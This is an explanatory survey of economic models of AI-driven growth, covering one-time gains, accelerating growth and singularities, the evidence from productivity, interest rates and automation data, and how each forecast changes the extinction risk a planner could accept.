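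Constant growth doesn't require x to be 1 if the number of AI researchers grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Economists usually assume the human population grows this way, but people decide how many AI systems to run, and a richer economy can afford more of them. Research can then become self-reinforcing, because it makes the economy richer and so funds more AI researchers, and steady growth again depends on the strength of that feedback.

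Growth from machines alone has a similar weakness. In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth settles at a constant rate because better software can't raise output beyond what the hardware allows. If new ideas also kept making hardware more productive, output per dollar of capital and the growth rate would both rise. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh prove that if an economy automates both production and research and saves a constant share of its output, growth becomes explosive once automation has gone far enough.

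*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* responds instead that the knife-edge argument assumes one particular equation and treats x as if it were drawn at random. Under a different equation, growth can keep speeding up without becoming infinite at a finite date, for example if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. This makes outcomes between steady growth and a singularity more plausible, but it doesn't support a constant growth rate of 10% or 20%.

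## The case that growth becomes explosive

If a richer economy pays for more AI researchers, growth might never settle at a constant rate. Each round of discoveries could raise income enough to fund a larger round, until income in the model becomes infinite on a particular date.

The algebra is short. In the last section, new ideas followed dA/dt = k × R^η × A^φ, where R is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. Suppose that twice the effort produces ideas twice as fast, so η is 1. When AI does the research, R rises in proportion to output, and output rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

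dA/dt = a × A^(1+φ)

where a is a constant. The growth rate of ideas is then g = a × A^φ, so if φ is above 0, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate. More exactly, g itself grows at the rate φ × g, which means that 1/g falls by φ every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, after

T = 1/(φ × g)

years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With φ = 1, T is 50 years if growth starts at 2% and 10 years if it starts at 10%.

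A can become infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last. In the 50-year example, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings takes 50 years in total.

| Years from now | Level with steady 2% growth | Level on the explosive path | Growth rate on the explosive path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
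| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The date of the singularity depends heavily on φ. If φ is 0.1 and growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity is 500 years away, so a model can contain a singularity that has no practical importance.

### Two kinds of explosion

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones worked out the conditions for explosive growth and distinguished two types. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the sense used here. Popular writing often blurs the two. The three economists think that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045, had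 Type I in mind, while the novelist Vernor Vinge seems to have meant Type II.

The growth rate keeps rising only if machines take over all production while technology keeps improving at its usual pace. In the last section, an economy that saved 20% of its output and produced $1.25 a year from each dollar of capital grew 20% a year from machines alone. If better technology also raised output per dollar of capital by 2% a year, growth would be 22% at first, 47% after 35 years and 97% after 70.

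A singularity requires AI to take over research too, though taking over research alone can be enough if φ is above 0. When tasks are weak links, AI must do all of them. Jones and Tonetti's simulations follow this pattern, and even their fast scenario doesn't reach infinite income until about 2060. When σ is 1, partial automation can be enough. In one example from Aghion, Jones and Jones, φ is 1/2 and machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. Income still becomes infinite, as long as 1% more ideas raises output by more than 0.5%.

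This result holds, although its published proof contained an error, which Trammell noticed and fixed. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, later posted a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that he found more elegant.

AI's abilities could explode without economic output doing the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. If physical work is essential, even an infinitely intelligent AI would add only modestly to output until it found ways to make that work far more productive.

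### Whether automating research is enough

Whether growth becomes explosive depends largely on a ratio from the last section, η/(1−φ), the percentage by which ideas eventually grow when research effort rises 1%. If AI does all the research but people still do much of the other work, output and the research it can pay for both grow about as fast as ideas do. A ratio above 1 therefore makes each round of improvement larger than the one before.

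Trammell and Korinek use a ratio of about one third, close to the 0.35 that Korinek and colleagues chose. At one third, a 10% improvement in ideas makes possible research that adds another 3.3%, then 1.1%, and the total never passes about 15%. Automating research alone therefore couldn't sustain even steady growth without a growing population. Even with a growing population, automating all of science would raise long-run growth in income per person only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

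The feedback is much stronger if machines also replace workers in production. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Extra output buys more capital, which produces more output, so a 1% improvement in ideas eventually raises output by 1/(1−α)%. The condition for a singularity becomes

η/(1−φ) + α > 1

Today α is roughly one third, so the sum is about two thirds and growth doesn't explode. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that, with a ratio of 0.32, α must be above 0.68 for growth to explode. Full automation would push α well past that, because machines would then provide everything except natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek put at less than 5% of the economy. With α at 0.95, the sum is about 1.27.

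In theory, growth explodes if machines do all the work in both production and research, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate economists have measured. But α would stay high only if AI left no essential work to people. If some remained, each extra machine would add less as machines became abundant, and α would shrink.

Automating research could also speed up the automation of production. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Even if the burst of discovery eventually faded, it might last long enough to produce machines that could do all other work.

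### Why AI researchers might get better returns

The ratio of one third is based on research done by people, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why it could be higher for AI. One is that the average researcher becomes less able as a larger share of the population goes into research. They cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the ratio would be about three fifths without this effect. An AI company can avoid the effect by copying its best model. Extra computing power can also go into one larger system, whereas extra people are separate brains that communicate slowly.

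The returns to research also look much better in the fields that matter most for AI. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the number of people working on it grew a fifth as fast, so the ratio is about 5. For AI software, the computing needed to reach a given ability has roughly halved each year, which is faster than the number of researchers has grown, so the ratio is above 1.

These figures probably overstate how much progress more researchers alone would have achieved, because some of it may have come from other inputs. Chip designers drew on discoveries in other industries, and AI researchers had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments.

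It is also unclear whether having many AI researchers can make up for their limited ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe. If breakthroughs depend on ability, running more copies of a mediocre system won't produce an explosion, and AI must become more capable as well as cheaper to run.

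### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these effects in a model with several research sectors, where progress in one sector helps the others. Two kinds of feedback raise growth. Better software lets the same chips do more research, including research on better chips, and higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if together they are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

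They then run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

A simplified calculation shows how such a small share could matter. Suppose software research had a ratio of 0.8, a number invented for this example, so that its own feedback would fade. Chip research has a ratio of about 5, so if AI did 5% of it, that would add 5% × 5 = 0.25. The total would be 1.05, just above the threshold. A model with several sectors can therefore explode even when no single sector would do so alone.

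The result can be fragile. If the ratio for chips were 3 in the same calculation, the total would be 0.95 and growth would fade. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough, but the speed of automation is one of the main things in dispute. It seems best to read the six years as what would happen if recent trends held and AI had already taken over software research completely.

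Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each source of feedback could by itself keep AI progress accelerating. It puts the odds at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for building more chips. These odds are judgments about progress in AI rather than in the whole economy.

### The argument from history

Erdil and Besiroglu add that explosive growth would return the economy to an older pattern. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, so growth sped up. Around 1900, higher incomes stopped leading to larger families in richer countries, and growth became steady. AI could restore the link between income and the number of workers, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

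This argument explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. It also explains why the steady growth of the past century may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI does the work. But estimates of output in the distant past are unreliable, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that institutions may explain more of the history of growth than population does.

They also argue that growth could pass 30% a year without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough to build. They estimate that the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software became as efficient as the human brain. At that price, growth would pass 30% if people saved about 20% of output. The brain may perform ten times as much computation as they assume, in which case the hardware would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Falling hardware prices could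 bring the cost back down to $15,000 in about eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They count any growth above 30% a year as explosive, so this is not an estimate of how likely a singularity is. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year would meet their definition, but its output would always remain finite.

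### Harder ideas and slow experiments

Ideas may get harder to find for two reasons, and AI would help with only the first. Researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new, but an AI that could absorb a whole field at once would largely avoid this problem. The easiest discoveries may also have been made already. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare research to fishing, where AI could improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". If the remaining discoveries get harder quickly enough, φ is so low that growth fades even when AI does all the research.

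Experiments also take time. On the 50-year path in the table, the tenth doubling takes 18 days and the twentieth takes 25 minutes. No one can train a new AI system, build a chip factory and collect the results in 25 minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows more generally that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Software improves quickly, so its loop could become very short, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training.

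This objection seems to rule out a literal singularity, but not very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek consider a world in which some experiments must be done in sequence, so technology can't improve faster than a certain rate however many researchers work on it. If machines did all the work in production, growth would still rise without limit, as in a Type I explosion, but it wouldn't become infinite on a particular date.

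Incentives could also slow research. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until something better comes along. If that happened almost immediately, the firm would earn little profit, and Aghion, Jones and Jones show that private research could then stop. Governments could pay for the research instead, so this is a reason to doubt that markets alone would produce a singularity.

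### Physical limits and the plateau

Defenders of explosive growth generally accept that physics rules out infinite output. Physics also limits progress in particular tasks. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly because thermodynamics caps the share of heat they can turn into useful energy. If energy is a weak link, improvements in computing can't make up for slow progress in energy.

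Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about 100-fold before reaching such limits, even if each unit of it needed as much land and energy as it does now. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. They calculate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the figure at more than 5,000. Land is the tighter limit, because about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land is already built up. That leaves room for a roughly 70-fold expansion, which Erdil and Besiroglu round up to 100.

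The effect of scarce resources also depends on whether machines can partly replace them. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where they can (σ is 1) and resources receive 5% of income. If technology improved at its usual pace, full automation would raise growth from 2% to about 27% a year and keep it there. If AI also did the research, growth would still explode. Resources would eventually limit growth only if they were harder to replace than this (σ below 1). Output could then grow only as fast as people or machines learned to use resources better. The share of income going to resources isn't rising noticeably today, which suggests that this limit is not yet close.

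Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, thinks that energy will replace human labor as the main constraint.

Once its defenders give up literal infinity, a singularity means a steep rise to a very high plateau. The explosive equation describes the economy for a while, until land, energy or the speed of experiments limits growth. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model AI software this way in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The size of the explosion in their model depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly returns diminish and how far software is from its physical limits. They give a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

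The height of the plateau has little effect on when the economy reaches it. On the 50-year path, output reaches 100 times its starting level six months before the date of the singularity, and 1,000 times its starting level 18 days before. In practice growth would start to slow earlier, as resources became scarce, but the paths to the two plateaus would look much the same until near the end. If growth then returned to its old rate, the singularity would amount to a one-time gain with a λ of 100 or 1,000.

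## What separates the three forecasts, and what the evidence shows

The three forecasts differ mainly on whether machines will eventually take over every essential task and on how strongly automated research speeds up further research. If people must keep doing even a few of those tasks, they end up limiting the whole economy, and AI brings a one-time gain. Growth can settle at a steady rate if the feedback from automated research is weak, but it explodes if the feedback is strong.

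### One model, three outcomes

Jones and Tonetti's model can produce all three futures, depending on these facts. Firms in the model do each task with a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines get better and wages rise, firms automate more tasks. Output grows, which pays for more research and so for better machines, though weak links slow this loop down.

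The numbers come from US data on private business since 1950. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. Together with the official data, this implies that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. In the computer industry the gap is 9.5 points.

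Jones and Tonetti run the model with each gap. With a gap of 3.6 percentage points, machines' advantage over people doubles about every 19 years. With a gap of 9.5 points, it doubles about every 7 years. The historical record isn't enough to predict what will happen to the last few percent of tasks, so they run three versions of the model for each gap.

| The last tasks | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
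|---|---|---|
| People always keep about 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls toward 0.5% | Growth rises quickly, then falls toward 0.5% |
| People's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Growth climbs very slowly toward 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Machines eventually do everything | Infinite income, but well after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the left-hand column, the one-time gain, the growth acceleration and the singularity follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years. Growth rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If this column is right, no growth statistic published this century will show which forecast is correct. Which one is correct would also matter less to the planner, because at the baseline discount rate a year of utility 75 years away counts only 22% as much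 as one today.

In the right-hand column, every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Even then, weak links delay the singularity for decades.

The 19% in the middle row is less solid than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the whole feedback loop in one number, Φ (phi), and growth explodes when it is above 1, much as in the condition in the last section. Below 1, growth settles at

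long-run growth rate = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The private-business run has a Φ of 0.95, which gives 19%. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.80 would give 4%. In the computing run, Φ is 2.06. The historical data are far too rough to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05, so they can't tell us whether the middle path leads to steady growth or to an explosion.

The result also depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check how consistent the results are. The gap also depends on σ, ranging from 2.2 points when σ is 0.1 to 6.2 points when σ is 0.5.

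The results have changed between versions too. In February 2026 the two economists presented a gap of 5 points, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of their talk. The estimate of income in 2060 went from 19% above trend in Jones's slides from that month to 13% in the March draft, and then to 15% in Jones's May slides. These changes are small compared with the one in the fast scenario, where growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% to 13%.

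### What the critics dispute

The model treats AI as a continuation of the automation under way since 1950, and both of its main critics object to this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that little in the model would have surprised a growth economist ten years ago.

Coey's most convincing objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at every task, while investors in a real economy would aim research at the bottlenecks, because whoever automates a bottleneck can expect to earn the most. However, investors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some of this targeting. The objection is stronger if AI makes research easier to redirect than it used to be.

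The model also treats AI research like any other research, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. Davidson and colleagues model the two separately, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Much of the difference comes from the order in which machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that research is automated at the same pace as childcare and construction, while Davidson and colleagues start with AI doing all software research. Starting with software seems more realistic, at least for research that needs only computers, because AI already does far more programming than childcare.

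Coey also doubts that estimates based on human researchers will still apply. Jones and Tonetti put the returns to research at one third, the same ratio that Trammell and Korinek use. This ratio reflects the work of Bloom and colleagues. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes their finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, which means research effort must double in that time to keep growth constant. AI might slow this decline by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, but Coey's only evidence for this so far is anecdotal.

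Another suggestion is to add digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside machines and people. This would change the results less than it seems to, because firms would buy digital workers with investment spending, as they buy machines, and the model could count them as a very productive kind of capital. The results depend on how many tasks digital workers could do, and how soon.

Finally, Coey notes that people often use AI to help with a task rather than to do it for them. The model rules this out, because either a person or a machine does each task. If AI made nurses and electricians steadily better at their work, productivity in the tasks that people keep would grow by more than 0.5% a year. Long-run growth would then be higher even if machines never took over those tasks.

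Bayesian Investor mostly accepts the model but rejects its numbers. The blog argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link, and expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. It estimates that the slow run implies they won't reach that level until the 2040s or later, and that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. It also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

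That last point is fair, but the case for robots by 2030 is weaker. It relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, and on the assumption that this trend will extend to physical work. METR's tasks are done at a computer, where an AI can practice easily and a mistake rarely breaks anything.

Jones has conceded part of the critics' case. In a Berkeley lecture, according to the blog Future Economist, he said technologists had been right about AI's progress in the last few years, though the weak-links model suggests they may overlook obstacles to deploying it. The May slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organized by the Pentagon's research agency in 2005. Their slow spread is good evidence that automation can be slow. But driverless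 taxis now carry passengers, so it isn't evidence that some tasks will stay with people forever, which the one-time forecast requires.

### Recent productivity growth

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, is the first place to look for signs that AI is already changing the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that U.S. labor productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, which began in late 2007. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the current trend at 2.5%.

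Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the faster growth. Fortune (2026) contrasts Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that the AI take-off was finally visible, with Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who joked that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The timing supports Slok, because *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which could explain how the acceleration began.

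*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, is more skeptical. Productivity rises when output grows or hours worked fall, and the paper argues that the recent gains have come mainly from falling hours. In the 1990s, by contrast, they came mainly from rising output from the first year. The latest figures look healthier. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. But a single quarter can mislead, and productivity grew by 2.1% over the full year.

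Even if AI caused the whole increase, the same figure would fit a temporary boost, the start of a lasting acceleration or the early years of a singularity. The computer boom that began in the mid-1990s lifted productivity growth for about a decade, then faded, leaving a one-time gain. The explosive path in the last section, which starts at 2% and reaches infinity after 50 years, has a growth rate of 2.2% after five years.

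Productivity data are more useful for ruling out fast versions of the forecasts. An economy on Jones and Tonetti's computing path would already be growing at more than 4% a year, so the United States isn't on that path. It could still join that path later if machines outside computing began to improve much faster.

### What AI can do, and what firms do with it

AI's abilities have improved much faster than productivity has. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

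This is direct evidence on whether machines will take over every task, but only for work done at a computer. It casts doubt on the lowest estimates of the gain, such as Acemoglu's forecast that AI will profitably automate about 5% of tasks in a decade. It is much weaker evidence on whether the gain will be one-time. Even a score of 100% would leave nursing, construction and childcare to people, and in the weak-links formula infinitely productive computer work raises output by only about 19%. A similar test of robots in ordinary homes and hospitals would be better evidence about growth.

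Firms also have to use these abilities before they affect the economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries that have adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth. But adoption explains little of the national increase since late 2022, most of which comes from a small set of industries. The full Kansas City Fed study leaves open whether the gains will stay in those industries or spread, as the gains from information technology did after its early years.

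All three forecasts are consistent with a wide gap between what AI can do and how much it is used, since any new technology takes time to spread. The gap would support the forecast of a one-time gain only if it persisted after firms had had time to reorganize, because that would suggest something essential was still missing.

Better AI may not bring the forecasters much closer together either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and found that their disagreements came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. Two experts could both see the Remote Labor Index reach 100% and still expect very different growth. A survey like this can't show which experts are right.

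### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their beliefs may be more informative than answers to a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023) that long-term interest rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings. In the standard model,

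real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + h

where ρ is the rate of pure discounting and γ the curvature, as before, g is the growth people expect in consumption and h is the yearly probability of extinction. A real rate is one adjusted for inflation. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 11% when they expect 10%. With γ at 2, the two rates are 5% and 21%.

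Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Long-term rates in 2023 were far below these levels, so they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked at bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields tended to fall. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as extinction or extreme abundance had become less likely.

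This is good evidence that investors were not confident of a growth acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they dismissed a singularity. If investors think there is a 10% chance of a singularity within 30 years, a bond that pays out in 30 years should lose 10% of its price, because a singularity would give them unlimited consumption and make an extra dollar worthless to them. That adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the bond's yearly yield. Even a 50% chance adds just 2.3 points.

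An extra dollar is equally worthless if everyone is dead, so a 10% chance of extinction would have the same effect on the bond. So would a certain one-time gain of 11%, if utility is logarithmic. A modest rise in long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expect a small but certain benefit, a small chance of an enormous benefit, or a small chance of extinction. A planner weighing AI's benefits against the risk of extinction needs to distinguish between these possibilities.

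Bond prices also carry little information about events after the bonds mature. Few governments borrow for longer than 30 years, while Jones and Tonetti's slow paths take 75 years to separate. Investors can also be wrong.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He reasoned that if computers were gradually replacing other inputs, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a rising share of income, and information technology should become a larger part of the economy. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

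Newer data are more mixed. Productivity growth has risen, but it is no higher than in the last computer boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers' share of output has also fallen, to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But computers' share of income is still well below its dot-com peak.

The fall in workers' share is the most interesting of these results because capital's share, which rises as workers' share falls, eventually separates Jones and Tonetti's three cases. Capital's share rises to 100% if machines take over everything, stays near its current level if people's tasks shrink without disappearing, and falls to zero if people always keep some tasks. If the recent trend is evidence for any of these cases, it is evidence for full automation.

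It is weak evidence, however. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, before generative AI could have had much effect. The rise could also reverse. Capital's share goes up when machines take over new tasks, but it goes down when they get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap. Even in an economy heading for a one-time gain, the share could rise for a long time before it fell.

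A lasting rise in computers' share of income would be harder to explain away, because weak links normally reduce an input's share as it becomes abundant. If that share kept rising while AI got cheaper, either AI would be taking over new tasks faster than the old ones lost value, or σ would be higher than economists think.

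## How much extinction risk each model makes acceptable

Nobody can yet tell which of the three forecasts is right, and the answer affects how much extinction risk a planner could justify. The acceptable risk ranges from less than 0.1% to nearly 100%, though the kind of growth explains only part of that range.

### One calculation in full

Suppose an AI doubles consumption at once, growth then continues at 2% a year, and γ is 2. At the baseline calibration, the utility of a year with consumption c is 7 − 1/c. The 7 is the same every year, so at a discount rate of 2% it adds up to 7/0.02 = 350 over all future years.

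The other part, 1/c, measures how far people are below the most utility they could have. Without AI it starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer. The planner discounts it by another 2% a year, so over all future years it adds up to 1/0.04 = 25. Welfare without AI is therefore

W₀ = 350 − 25 = 325

Doubling consumption halves 1/c in every year and leaves the 350 unchanged:

W₁ = 350 − 12.5 = 337.5

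The risk cutoff is then

δ* = 1 − 325/337.5 = 3.7%

A planner with these preferences should adopt the AI if the chance of extinction is below 3.7%, or about 1 in 27.

For the other forecasts, only the number subtracted from 350 changes. If consumption grows by 10% a year, 1/c shrinks faster and adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. Welfare is then 341.7 and the cutoff is 4.9%. In an immediate singularity, 1/c is zero from the start, so welfare is 350 and the cutoff is 7.1%.

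The general formula for a one-time gain of λ is

W₁ = ū/r − λ^(1−γ)/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g₀)], when γ is above 1

W₁ = ū/r + g₀/r² + (log λ)/r, when γ is 1

### The cutoffs compared

| If the AI works | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 1% | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.05% | New calculation |
| One-time gain of 18% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% | New calculation |
| Consumption doubles once | 9.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | New calculation |
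| Consumption rises tenfold once | 24.8% | 6.5% | 2.5% | New calculation |
| 10% growth forever | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% | Jones for γ = 2 and 3 |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% | Jones |

Jones didn't calculate cutoffs for one-time gains. Those rows are new calculations from his formula, as are the unattributed cutoffs in the rest of this discussion. His table also uses γ = 1.01 instead of exact log utility, and gives cutoffs of 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity. The singularity cutoff is below 100% because γ = 1.01 still limits utility, though the limit of 106 is far above today's level of about 6.

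Jones's 2025 slides on safety spending give lower figures of 33% with log utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The table follows the working paper, whose formula gives 4.9% for 10% growth at γ = 2.

The forecast matters most with log utility, where the cutoff for a singularity is about 700 times the cutoff for a 1% gain. When γ is 2 or 3, it matters mainly among the smaller gains at the top of the table. At γ = 2, going from a 1% gain to a doubling of consumption raises the cutoff almost fiftyfold. Going from there to infinite consumption doesn't quite double it, because the first doubling already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. At γ = 3, doubling consumption once is worth slightly more than 10% growth forever.

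So a planner who believes γ is 2 or 3 doesn't need to know whether growth will become explosive. It would be much more useful to know whether AI will make people a few percent richer or twice as rich.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, goes further and comments that moving from 10% growth to infinite growth barely affects Jones's results. That is fair for γ = 3, where the cutoff rises from 1.9% to 2.6%. At γ = 2 it rises by almost half, which is hard to call negligible when the stakes are human survival.

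### What the published forecasts would justify

Acemoglu's forecast, a gain of about 1%, corresponds to the first row. We can check that row's log utility result in dollars. Jones puts average consumption at $40,000, so a 1% gain is worth $400 a year at today's prices. Under log utility, a 1% gain adds the same amount of utility however rich people become, so at a discount rate of 2% all the future gains together are worth 50 times as much, or $20,000. The planner risks 350 years of consumption for each person alive today, or $14 million. Risking $14 million to gain $20,000 makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 0.14%, or 1 in 700. With γ = 2, it would have to be below about 1 in 1,300.

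Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of about 7% over ten years, which raises the cutoff to 1.0% with log utility and 0.5% with γ = 2. These cutoffs are a little too high because the calculation assumes the whole gain arrives at once. Spreading it evenly over the decade lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 by nearly a fifth.

The second row roughly matches Jones and Tonetti's case in which AI does all computer-based work with infinite productivity. Even that would justify a risk of only 1.2% at γ = 2. Their model gives a much larger one-time gain, 3.6-fold, if machines take over all but the last 5% of tasks. If that gain came at once and growth then returned to 2%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 5.3%, which is higher than the cutoff for permanent 10% growth. Someone who expects weak links to hold back the economy can therefore accept a larger risk than someone who expects permanently faster growth.

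Modest forecasts of faster growth, such as Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5%, also give modest cutoffs. If growth rose to 4% and stayed there, the cutoff would be 12.5% with log utility, 2.5% with γ = 2 and 1.0% with γ = 3. At 30% growth, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, the cutoffs would be 67%, 6.3% and 2.3%.

The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% and 10%. If the true risk were 5%, a planner with γ = 3 would refuse every AI in the table, and a planner with γ = 2 would accept only the tenfold gain and the immediate singularity. If it were 10%, the planner with γ = 2 would refuse those too, but a planner with log utility would still accept both, as well as 10% growth. The survey asked about AI in general, so its answers may be too high or too low for any particular system.

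### If growth would slow down without AI

All of these cutoffs assume that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. According to notes on a lecture Jones gave to Markus' Academy (2023), an online seminar series at Princeton, faster growth without AI lowers the cutoff for a singularity. People who would get rich sooner anyway have less reason to risk extinction for AI's benefits.

Conversely, AI could justify some extinction risk even if growth statistics showed no acceleration. Jones suggests AI may be just the latest of the great inventions that keep growth at 2%. If growth would fall to 1% without it, the cutoff would be 7.1% with log utility, 2.6% with γ = 2 and 1.3% with γ = 3. Each of these is more than a one-time gain of 18% would justify at the baseline.

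If AI instead raised growth to 10% and growth without it were 1%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. Growth without AI gets much less attention than the effects of AI, but at γ = 2 it matters about as much as the difference between 10% growth and a singularity.

### Two other calculations

In Jones's other model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year. With log utility, the best choice is 40 years, which means accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 55-fold gain in consumption.

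One in three is the risk the planner would choose, while the cutoffs in the table are the highest risks the planner would tolerate. Jones's model also assumes that consumption grows only while the AI is running. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension adds 2% growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. With these changes, the optimal time to keep the AI running falls from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility.

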